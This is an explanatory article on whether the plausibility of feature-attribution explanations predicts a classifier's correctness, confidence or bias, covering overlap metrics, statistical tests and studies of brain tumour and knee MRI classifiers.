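# Whether the Plausibility of an Explanation Predicts Model Correctness, Uncertainty and Bias

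## Plausibility and what it might predict

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable. The plausibility of an explanation is how sensible or convincing it looks to people, given what they know about the task. Researchers often rank explanation methods by plausibility. Users tend to take a plausible explanation as a sign that the answer is probably right, that the model's confidence is justified, and that the model has probably learned the task properly. Experiments can test each of these inferences.

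Most of the experiments use feature attributions, which are numbers that estimate how much each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) contributed to the model's output. Wang and Wang (2022) give the general form in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. A classifier *f* takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns a score for each class. An attribution method takes *f*, *x* and one class, and returns a number for each of the *d* features. Some methods work backwards through the network from the output, while others alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these numbers as colours over an image.

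*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) uses the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies. A heatmap looks plausible if it highlights the parts of the insect that people use to tell the two apart, but not if it highlights the flower in the same photograph, since a flower is no evidence that the insect on it is a bee.

In text, attributions appear as highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a film review whose writer calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. If a classifier labels the review positive or negative, a reader will accept a highlight on "interesting" or "disappointed" but will wonder about one on "Iran".

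People can judge plausibility by eye, or researchers can approximate that judgment with an overlap score, which measures how closely a feature attribution matches the region or words that people marked as relevant. For images, this human annotation is often an outline or a box around an object. For text, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a hate-speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels.

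### Plausibility and faithfulness

A convincing explanation can misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real grounds. Later surveys, including *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), still treat the two as separate criteria.

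Wang and Wang showed that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. They used a sparse linear classifier for images of handwritten digits. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the products show exactly how it reached a score. For each image, they checked whether the pixel with the largest product fell inside a box around the digit, a test called the pointing game. It did for every image. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that this pixel had the largest product for every class. This raised all class scores by the same amount, so the predictions didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was as exact as before.

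An edge detector makes no use of the classifier, yet it would do well in the pointing game, because it traces the outlines in a picture and outlines lie on objects. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite experiments in which saliency maps from real explanation methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

The film review shows that even a technically faithful highlight can hide the reason for a model's decision. In some text classifiers, a selector picks out words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the selector could choose the label based on "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", because its training rewarded it for imitating human highlights. The reader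 would see a sensible word without learning that "Iran" determined the label.

### The validity assumption

Between people, a good reason usually counts in favour of a conclusion. Argument depends on this, and someone who gives convincing reasons for a false claim seems dishonest. Jin, Li and Hamarneh use the term "validity assumption" for the expectation that a conclusion is likely to be true if its explanation is plausible. Users apply the same expectation to software. For example, a person who does not know the right answer may trust a text classifier more when it highlights content words than when it highlights punctuation.

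The habit has some basis in how models learn. A model that has learned the features people use may well make fewer errors, and Jin, Li and Hamarneh grant that training a model towards human annotations can improve its predictions. So the validity assumption may hold for a particular model on a particular task, but nothing in how attribution methods are built makes it hold. An attribution method receives the model, the input and a class, but not the true label. If a classifier mistakes a striped fly for a bee, the method computes each pixel's contribution to "bee" just as it would for a real bee. If the score came from the stripes, a faithful heatmap will cover them and look reasonable.

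A plausible explanation of a wrong prediction is misleading. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that developers produce more misleading explanations when they choose explanation methods for plausibility without regard to correctness, because this makes both right and wrong predictions look better. How often misleading explanations occur in practice has to be measured, and some of the data come from medical scans.

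Correct predictions can also come with implausible heatmaps. Wang and Wang tested an untrained version of VGG-16, an image classifier, with random weights. It classified 0.102% of ordinary photographs correctly. They then altered each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, to push the network towards the correct label. The untrained network's accuracy rose to 99.956%, compared with 72.230% for a trained one on the original photographs, but its heatmaps remained far less plausible than the trained network's. The set-up is artificial because the alteration requires knowing the correct label in advance, but it shows that correct predictions do not always have plausible explanations.

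The plausibility of explanations could in principle reveal a model's errors even if the explanations are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, yet users who trust the more plausible ones will make better decisions. They conclude that better user performance shows only a correlation between plausibility and model performance, and is no evidence of faithfulness. The thought experiment leaves open how the system would know when the model is wrong, and real methods lack this knowledge. Here, "informative plausibility" means that plausibility differs enough between right and wrong predictions for a user to tell them apart. As the thought experiment shows, this is a separate question from whether a heatmap is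 faithful to the model.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that if an explanation's plausibility is independent of the model's correctness, a person who uses plausibility to accept or reject the model's answers can never do better with the model than the better of the two would do alone. In a simplified case, the model is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*. The person accepts a share *a* of the model's answers, regardless of which are right, and decides the rest unaided. If the person is equally accurate on both groups of cases, the team is right with probability *am* + (1 − *a*)*h*, which is a weighted average of *m* and *h* and so cannot exceed the larger. To do better, the person has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and explanations help with that only if right answers tend to have more plausible explanations.

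### Why a low score is ambiguous

A plausibility score depends on the model, the explanation method and the human reference. A known example is a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Nauta and colleagues note that its heatmap, which highlights the snow, would score badly against an outline of the animal even though it correctly shows how this bad classifier works. The low score would be due to the model's reliance on the background.

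A sound model could produce the same low score if the classifier responds to the animal's head but the explanation method wrongly places the weight on the background. A viewer cannot tell this case from the snow case by looking. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the combinations of working and faulty models with working and faulty explanation methods. It marks only one in which a person judging by visual plausibility reaches the right conclusion.

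The human annotation can also be flawed. Annotators mark the evidence they would use themselves, and a model may find valid evidence that they missed. Many annotations were never meant to show reasons, because researchers often reuse boxes and outlines that mark where an object is. A model that uses legitimate context, such as an object's surroundings, then scores lower. High scores are ambiguous too. As Dembinsky and colleagues observe, a heatmap that always highlights the middle of the image can score well without any reference to the model, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject there.

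Plausibility could still be predictive despite these ambiguities. If researchers keep the model and the explanation method fixed and compare plausibility scores across many inputs, a constant flaw in the method cannot by itself make the scores differ between right and wrong predictions. But a method may be more faithful on some inputs than on others, and annotations also vary in quality, so even a clear difference does not show whether the model, the method or the annotations caused it.

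### Correctness, confidence and bias

A prediction is correct if it matches the true label. To test whether plausibility predicts correctness, one compares how plausible the explanations are for correct and incorrect predictions.

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction, and calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct predictions. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. A link between plausibility and confidence may not help anyone find errors. If the model is badly calibrated, plausible heatmaps may accompany confident predictions that are wrong. If it is well calibrated, low confidence already signals likely errors, and plausibility is useful only to the extent that it adds information beyond confidence. Plausibility could also identify errors without being linked to confidence.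 For example, a model might assign 99% to nearly every prediction, right or wrong, and a plausibility score that separated errors from correct answers would then have almost no relation to confidence.

Bias here is a property of a whole model. It often takes the form of a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it, like the snow behind the wolves. Suppose a wolf detector relies only on the background, and 90 of 100 test photographs of wolves have snow in them, so it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. If the heatmaps are faithful, all 100 lie on the background and look implausible. Anyone who inspects them will discover the shortcut but won't be able to tell which ten predictions are wrong. Suppose another model has no shortcut but sometimes confuses two similar breeds, and its heatmaps always lie on the animal. They correctly show no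 reliance on the background, but they don't help identify its mistakes either.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose measuring the usefulness of explanations separately for each goal, as the correlation between plausibility and what the user wants to detect, such as decision errors when verifying a prediction or biased features when looking for bias. Their definition of misleading explanations excludes implausible explanations of correct predictions, because these may expose a bias or point to something new in the data. But they are false alarms for a user who only wants to know whether to accept the prediction.

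### How common the criterion is

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, 312 of which introduced an explanation method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable, which is an informal appeal to plausibility. Another 58% (181 papers) included some quantitative evaluation. Using this review, Jin, Li and Hamarneh report that 68 of the 181 (37.6%) used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the review's other eleven criteria. They also cite a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% of whom chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

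A newer review by Dembinsky and colleagues, covering papers up to January 2025, examined 362 papers that proposed a way of evaluating explanations or a variant of one. The largest group, 119 papers, compared explanations with a reference built into a dataset. The reference came from human annotations in 69 of these papers (19% of the total) and from synthetic data with a known rule behind the labels in the other 50. Because the review left out papers that merely reused an existing metric, the 19% does not measure how often papers use human annotations this way, and comparing it with the earlier 37.6% cannot show a trend.

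Direct human judgment is much rarer than computed scores. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. They did not count comparisons with human labels. The figure is probably too low, since they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned user testing. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of a smaller set of papers from leading conferences. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise their share to only 7%.

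These evaluations are usually meant to compare explanation methods, and few were designed to show whether plausibility predicts anything. Dembinsky and colleagues pass on a recommendation to score only inputs that the model classified correctly and with sufficient confidence, so that the model's errors do not count against the explanation method. Researchers who follow it discard the cases they would need to find out whether explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong or unsure.

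## How a plausibility score is computed and tested

To test whether explanations look less plausible when a model is wrong, researchers must score each explanation's plausibility. Most compute an overlap score, because one set of human annotations can be reused for any number of models and explanation methods. The alternative is to ask people for ratings, which costs more and must be repeated for every new set of explanations.

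### Overlap scores for images

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two regions coincide. A heatmap gives every pixel a value, so researchers first choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. If *S* is the set of pixels they keep and *H* is the set inside the human annotation, then

IoU = |*H* ∩ *S*| / |*H* ∪ *S*|

Intersection over union is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions).

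The pointing game, which Wang and Wang used in their digit experiment, first appeared in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It counts a hit if the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the annotation and a miss otherwise, and the score for a set of images is

hits / (hits + misses)

The original version also counts a hit up to 15 pixels outside the object, as a concession to methods that produce very coarse heatmaps.

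Feature portion is the share of the heatmap's total weight that falls inside the annotation. If *s* is the value of a pixel, then

feature portion = (sum of *s* over the pixels in *H*) / (sum of *s* over all pixels)

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) used this score for medical scans in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same ratio to electrical signals under the name "relevance mass accuracy". *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) reports it as the "energy-based pointing game", alongside IoU and the ordinary pointing game.

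A small example shows how the three scores can conflict. Suppose an image has 16 cells and an annotator has marked the middle four, shown in bold. The numbers are the heatmap's values.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **9** | **3** | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **3** | **3** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cell with the highest value lies inside the annotation, so the pointing game score is 1. The marked cells hold 18 of the total weight of 30, so the feature portion is 0.60. A threshold at half the highest value keeps only the cell with the value 9, which is one of the four marked cells, so the IoU is 0.25. A threshold of 2 keeps exactly the four marked cells, so the IoU is 1.

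If the top right cell has the value 10 instead of 1, the pointing game score drops from 1 to 0 and the feature portion falls to 0.46. The IoU falls to 0.20, again with a threshold at half the highest value.

Researchers set the IoU threshold in different ways, so IoU values from papers with different rules are not comparable. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, used a fixed value of 0.5 for one heatmap method and one standard deviation above the mean for another. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) describes testing 19 thresholds to find the best one for each method. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* bases the size of the highlighted region on the size of the annotation.

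A plausibility score means little without a baseline, because an uninformative explanation can also score high. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a feature portion equal to the share of the image that the annotator marked, which is 0.25 in the grid above. If an electrical disturbance lasts for nearly the whole recording, almost any heatmap will score well on both IoU and feature portion. In the original pointing game, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on one collection of everyday photographs, while the best explanation method scored 85.1%. On a second collection, with smaller and more crowded objects, the centre scored only 27.7%.

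A heatmap's IoU falls if it highlights the background or misses parts of the object, whereas its feature portion falls only if it highlights the background. Jin and colleagues chose feature portion because their annotations for knee scans were boxes around a whole piece of cartilage, not outlines of the tear, so a good heatmap would not need to fill them.

### Overlap scores for text

For text, the units are words or parts of words, called tokens. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, uses two main kinds of score. If an explanation simply selects some tokens, precision is the share of selected tokens that people also marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the explanation selected. Token F1 combines them:

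F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people marked four words in a review, and an explanation selects five words, including three of those four. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. IoU is 0.50, because three words are in both sets and six are in at least one.

Many explanations score every token instead of selecting some. One can sort the tokens by score and calculate precision and recall for the top token, the top two and so on. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every token that people marked ranks above every unmarked one. A random order gives an AUPRC of roughly the share of tokens that are marked, so AUPRC values also need a baseline.

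People do not fully agree on the evidence. Individual annotators in *ERASER* reached an average token F1 of only 0.62 against the majority vote, which included their own votes, for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and 0.80 for film reviews. Annotators also often mark enough evidence to justify a label and then stop, so an explanation can lose precision by highlighting valid evidence that nobody marked. *ERASER* therefore includes exhaustive annotations for some of the test data.

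### Comparison with human ratings

When researchers measure plausibility by asking people, the wording of the question matters. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) reports about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, who answered six questions about explanations from 20 methods. One question asked whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the predicted class, which is close to plausibility. Others asked about trust and ease of understanding. A heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the prediction "cat" is easy to understand but not plausible, so an overall "quality" rating would mix different properties.

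In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tested how closely overlap scores follow people's ratings. They used 100 photographs of cats and dogs, an older image classifier (VGG-19) and Grad-CAM, a common method that produces smooth, coarse heatmaps. They recruited 200 people online to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the heatmaps explained the animal in the picture.

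The researchers then scored the same heatmaps against two human references. The first was an exact outline of the animal. The second was a graded mask that combined the marks of ten people per image, who had marked the areas that best represented the animal. Areas that more people chose, such as the face, counted for more. The score was 1 minus the average pixel-by-pixel difference between heatmap and mask, so it needed no threshold.

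The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the scores from the graded masks and 0.27 with those from the outlines, so the scores account for only about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings. The two computed scores agreed much better with each other (0.90) than with the ratings. Some of the gap comes from the raters, who never rated a heatmap below 3, even though several had computed scores below 0.3, mostly because they highlighted only one of several animals. Raters also treated blocky heatmaps from another method, LIME, differently from smooth ones with similar scores.

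Mohseni and colleagues found that people penalize an explanation more for missing parts of the object than for highlighting background. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) found the same tendency with 90 participants, who saw each heatmap drawn in nine ways and were asked which versions captured an object outlined in the photograph. Approval rose with IoU, but participants approved more versions when the heatmap spread beyond the object (3.59 of the nine on average) than when it covered too little of it (2.41).

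People tend to prefer a heatmap that covers the whole annotation and some area outside it to one that covers only part of the annotation. IoU cannot reproduce this preference. If an annotation has four cells, a heatmap that covers those four and four others has an IoU of 0.50, and so does one that covers only two of the four. Feature portion reverses the preference. If the weight is evenly spread, the larger heatmap scores 0.50 and the smaller one scores 1. But how well a score matches people's judgments may depend on the task and the raters. Neurosurgeons' ratings of brain-scan heatmaps had a correlation of 0.57 with feature portion and 0.59 with MSFI, a variant for several types of scan.

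An overlap score could still be useful if it predicted how accurately people judge a classifier's answers with the help of a heatmap. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* tested this by showing people a photograph, the classifier's answer and a heatmap, and asking them to accept or reject the answer. The highest correlation between an overlap score and the accuracy of these decisions was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of images, were between −0.12 and 0.07. The analysis included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it cannot show whether low overlap helps people to reject wrong answers.

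Counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, have the same problem as heatmaps. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), seven computed metrics matched human ratings poorly, and the correlations varied between datasets in both direction and size. A finding about an overlap score is therefore weak evidence about what people would conclude from the same explanations.

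### Predictions, explanation methods and models

Researchers can compare plausibility scores between predictions, explanation methods or models. To help a user decide whether to accept an answer, they have to compare predictions. They keep the model and explanation method fixed, score each prediction separately, and check whether correct predictions score higher than wrong ones.

Researchers compare explanation methods by having each one explain the same predictions of the same model. The model's accuracy is therefore identical for all of them, so the ranking gives no information about correctness. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, add that a metric should rank the methods in roughly the same order on every image. Otherwise, the average ranking is a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. They call this a test of reliability,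 which is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid.

To compare models, researchers average each model's scores over a dataset. Bang and colleagues did this for 195 image classifiers and found that some accurate models had low averages and some less accurate ones had high averages. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models in nearly the same order, although they can disagree sharply on a single heatmap, as in the grid above. The averages also depended on the heatmap method. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use token F1 and AUPRC to judge whether a model reasons as people do. They object to calling such a score the "accuracy" of an explanation, because it does not measure faithfulness.

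Plausibility may correlate with accuracy across models but not with correctness across a single model's predictions. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and all its heatmaps score 0.7, while model B is right 70% of the time and all its heatmaps score 0.5. The more accurate model has the higher average score, but neither model's scores help a user find its errors, because its right and wrong predictions score the same.

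A plausibility score can also separate right from wrong predictions perfectly within each model and still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose model C is right 90% of the time, with scores of 0.4 for right predictions and 0.2 for wrong ones. Model D is right 70% of the time, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Model D has the higher average score (0.64 against 0.38), so someone who chose between the two by average plausibility would pick the less accurate model.

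### Testing whether plausibility separates right from wrong

The Mann–Whitney U test is the usual way to test whether scores differ between right and wrong predictions. It pairs every right prediction with every wrong one, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right predictions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The right prediction has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so *U* is 4. The test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if right and wrong predictions had the same distribution of scores.

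Dividing *U* by the number of pairs gives the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, again with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means every right prediction scores higher than every wrong one. In the example, the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

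Spearman correlation suits a comparison between plausibility and confidence, because both are numbers on a scale. It ranks the predictions by each number and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of predictions. If five predictions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by confidence and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by plausibility, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Jin and colleagues used Spearman correlation for confidence and the Mann–Whitney test for correctness. They regarded correctness as the better measure of decision quality, since the model's probabilities might be badly calibrated.

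A modest difference may be of little use in practice. Suppose a model makes 80 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, and a person judges each heatmap to be plausible or implausible:

| Heatmap | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 60 | 12 | 83% |
| Implausible | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Before seeing a heatmap, the user knows that an answer has an 80% chance of being right. A plausible heatmap raises this only to 83%, and an implausible one lowers it to 71%. Out of 100 answers, a user who rejected every answer with an implausible heatmap would catch 8 errors, but would also throw out 20 right answers and accept 12 wrong ones.

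Pairing every right prediction with every wrong one gives 1,600 pairs. In 480 pairs, only the right prediction has a plausible heatmap, and in 880 the two are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (480 + 440)/1,600, or 0.575.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of predictions. For these 100 predictions, a two-sided Mann–Whitney test gives about 0.18, which researchers would not normally call significant. With 1,000 predictions in the same proportions, it gives about 0.00002, although the AUROC would still be 0.575 and the heatmaps would be no more useful.

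### When the class explains the difference

A large difference can also come from something the user already knows, such as the predicted class. Suppose a model predicts class A 50 times and is right 48 times, and predicts class B 50 times and is right 32 times. Every heatmap scores 0.8 for class A and 0.4 for class B.

The 80 right predictions have an average score of (48 × 0.8 + 32 × 0.4)/80, or 0.64. The 20 wrong ones have an average of (2 × 0.8 + 18 × 0.4)/20, or 0.44. The AUROC over all predictions is 0.75, which looks much better than in the previous example. But within each predicted class, the right and wrong predictions have identical scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score only reflects which class the model predicted, and the user already has that from the model's output.

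Repeating the test within each predicted class controls for differences in plausibility between classes. Jin and colleagues did this after finding that heatmaps for one grade of brain tumour scored higher than those for the other. Object size can also confound the test, because high overlap scores are easier to reach for large objects. If the classifier also recognises large objects more reliably, plausibility will seem to predict correctness even if it does not do so among objects of similar size.

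### What the score adds to confidence

Plausibility also has to add information beyond the model's confidence, which a user can read faster than they can judge a heatmap. In the example of classes A and B, suppose the model's confidence is 96% for each of the first 50 predictions and 64% for each of the other 50. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 48 of the first group and 32 of the second are right. Plausibility still has an AUROC of 0.75, but a user who knows the confidence learns nothing more from the heatmap about whether a prediction is right.

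Researchers can test whether plausibility adds information beyond confidence by comparing the plausibility scores of right and wrong predictions made with similar confidence. They can also test whether a statistical model predicts correctness better on new data when it uses both confidence and plausibility than when it uses confidence alone. A strong Spearman correlation between plausibility and confidence cannot show whether plausibility adds information. It may even mean that the heatmap mostly duplicates the information in the confidence score, a possibility that Jin and colleagues raise about the methods they tested.

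### Scores that already contain accuracy

A test of whether plausibility predicts correctness is unfair if the plausibility score is partly calculated from correctness. Suppose every heatmap has an IoU of 0.3, and a researcher defines plausibility as the average of the IoU and the prediction's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Right predictions then score 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The AUROC is 1, even though the IoU is the same for right and wrong predictions.

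A framework from the US Food and Drug Administration may have this flaw. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) define plausibility as the agreement between an explanation and a human annotation, which excludes model accuracy. But in their case study, which compares two heatmap methods on a detector of breast lesions in synthetic X-ray images, they say they calculated the average plausibility scores from both IoU and model accuracy. The main text gives no formula for combining the two, and the scores break the rule only if they were combined into a single number rather than reported side by side.

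The flaw would not change which heatmap method scored higher in Lago and colleagues' comparison. Both methods explained the same detector, so averaging in its accuracy would narrow the gap between their scores but keep their order. The flaw would matter to anyone who used the combined score to show that plausible heatmaps accompany correct answers.

An overlap score can also depend on correctness through the annotation. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, its label is "dog", and the classifier answers "cat" with a heatmap on the cat. The heatmap scores close to 0 against a box around the dog, although a user who sees the answer "cat" and a heatmap on the cat will find it plausible. The score seems to detect the error because the box depends on the true label, which the user does not have. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*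 left wrong predictions out of its overlap scores for this reason, which avoids the problem but makes it impossible to compare scores for right and wrong predictions.

The original pointing game instead avoids the mismatch by producing the heatmap for the labelled class, whatever the model predicted. It may therefore score an explanation of an answer the model did not give. A test of correctness needs a heatmap for the predicted class and an annotation that does not depend on whether the prediction is right. Jin and colleagues had such an annotation for their brain scans, because doctors outline a tumour the same way whether it is low-grade or high-grade.

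## Heatmaps and prediction errors in brain and knee scans

The most direct test of informative plausibility comes from medical imaging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) scored heatmaps from 16 explanation methods for a brain tumour classifier and compared the scores for right and wrong predictions. In a longer journal paper, Jin and colleagues repeated the test with a different design and added a second task on knee injuries. Both papers used convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time.

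The brain classifier sorts gliomas, a type of brain tumour, into lower-grade and high-grade. For each case it receives four kinds of MRI scan: T1, T1C (with a contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. The scans come from BraTS 2020, a public collection in which doctors outlined the tumours. In the journal paper, the researchers trained five networks on the same cases, varying only the random starting weights, and tested them all on the same 74 cases. On average, the networks classified 89.5% of the test cases correctly.

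The knee classifier uses three MRI views to predict whether the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the joint, is torn. Weina Jin, who has a medical degree, drew the boxes used as human annotations. The researchers again trained five networks, which were right only 69.8% of the time.

Ten of the 16 explanation methods work backwards through the network, and the other six alter parts of the scan. One of these six, Occlusion, slides a small patch across the scan, covering one area at a time. Another, Feature Ablation, blanks out irregular pieces that follow boundaries in the image. The knee test included 12 of the 16 methods.

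### How MSFI weights the scans

Neurosurgeons give some of the four brain scans more attention than others. One said that T1C took up 90% of the time spent reading a case. A doctor rated a Feature Ablation heatmap 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumour well on FLAIR but should have prioritised T1C.

Jin and colleagues therefore developed modality-specific feature importance (MSFI). It calculates the feature portion separately for each kind of scan and takes a weighted average:

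MSFI = Σ (φₘ × FPₘ) / Σ φₘ

Here FPₘ is the feature portion for scan *m*, and φₘ is the importance of that scan to the model. The importance is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors:

φₘ = Σ [|*c*|! (*M* − |*c*| − 1)! / *M*!] × (*v*(*c* ∪ {*m*}) − *v*(*c*))

*M* is the number of kinds of scan, and the sum runs over every set *c* that leaves out scan *m*. In the journal paper, *v*(*c*) is the model's performance on the test set (accuracy, for the brain task) when the researchers blank out every scan that is not in *c*. Suppose accuracy with two scans, A and B, is 50% with neither, 80% with A alone, 70% with B alone and 90% with both. A adds 30 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points, and B's is 15.

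Suppose the four brain scans have importances of 0.6 for T1C, 0.2 for FLAIR and 0.1 each for T1 and T2. If 80% of the heatmap's weight on T1C falls inside the tumour, and 20% of its weight on each of the other scans does, the MSFI is 0.56. If the 80% is on T2 instead, and the other three scans have 20%, the MSFI is 0.26. The ordinary feature portion is 0.35 in both cases if each scan carries the same total weight.

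The importances come from the model's accuracy, but for a given network they are the same for every case, whether its prediction is right or wrong, so they do not give MSFI an unfair advantage in predicting correctness. However, they make MSFI an imperfect measure of plausibility, because they reflect the scans the model relies on, which may not be the ones doctors consider important.

### Right and wrong predictions on brain tumours

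On the brain task, more plausible heatmaps tended to accompany more confident predictions. The Spearman correlation between MSFI and the model's prediction probability ranged from 0.18 to 0.60 and was statistically significant for all 16 methods. The link with correctness was weaker. Jin and colleagues used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether MSFI was higher for correct predictions, and the difference was significant at the 0.025 threshold for six of the 16 methods.

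| Method | Correlation with probability | Median MSFI, right predictions | Median MSFI, wrong predictions | Right significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Feature Ablation | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Input×Gradient | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.38 | No |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.71 | Yes |
| DeepLift | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Yes |
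| Gradient SHAP | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Deconvolution | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | No |
| Gradient | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.76 | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.80 | No |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 | No |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | No |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 | No |
| Feature Permutation | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | No |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |

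Occlusion did best, with a median score of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones (p < 0.0005), but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Of the five networks' 370 predictions, about 331 were right and 39 wrong. A doctor who doubted every prediction whose Occlusion heatmap scored below 0.55 would doubt about 165 right predictions. With a cut-off of 0.24, the doctor would accept about half of the wrong predictions.

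The six methods that passed are among the seven with the highest correlations with probability. This would make sense if wrong predictions tend to have lower probabilities and the heatmaps mostly duplicate the information in those probabilities. Jin and colleagues note that a chest X-ray study also found a link between plausibility and confidence.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also cites earlier work in which the group measured "verifiability", the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the probability that the model gave to the true label. The correlations were around 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 explanation methods on brain tumour grading. But when a prediction is right, the probability of the true label is the model's confidence. If a classifier is right about nine times out of ten, a correlation of this size could come almost entirely from a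 link between plausibility and confidence, and would then be weak evidence that plausibility predicts errors.

### The difference between tumour grades

Some of the difference in heatmap scores between right and wrong predictions came from tumour grade. For every method, heatmaps scored significantly higher on high-grade tumours than on lower-grade ones, whether Jin and colleagues grouped the cases by predicted or true grade.

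The researchers therefore repeated the test within each predicted grade. Among "high-grade" predictions, correct ones still scored significantly higher than incorrect ones for Occlusion (p = 0.003) and Feature Ablation (p = 0.01), but the other four methods no longer showed a significant difference. Among "lower-grade" predictions, no method showed one. The score ranges of correct and incorrect predictions still overlapped in both groups.

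The smaller groups also contain fewer errors, so a method could have lost significance because the grade had caused its original result or because too few wrong predictions remained to detect a real difference. The two methods that remained significant would also fail a simple correction for testing 16 methods, which would lower the threshold from 0.025 to about 0.0016.

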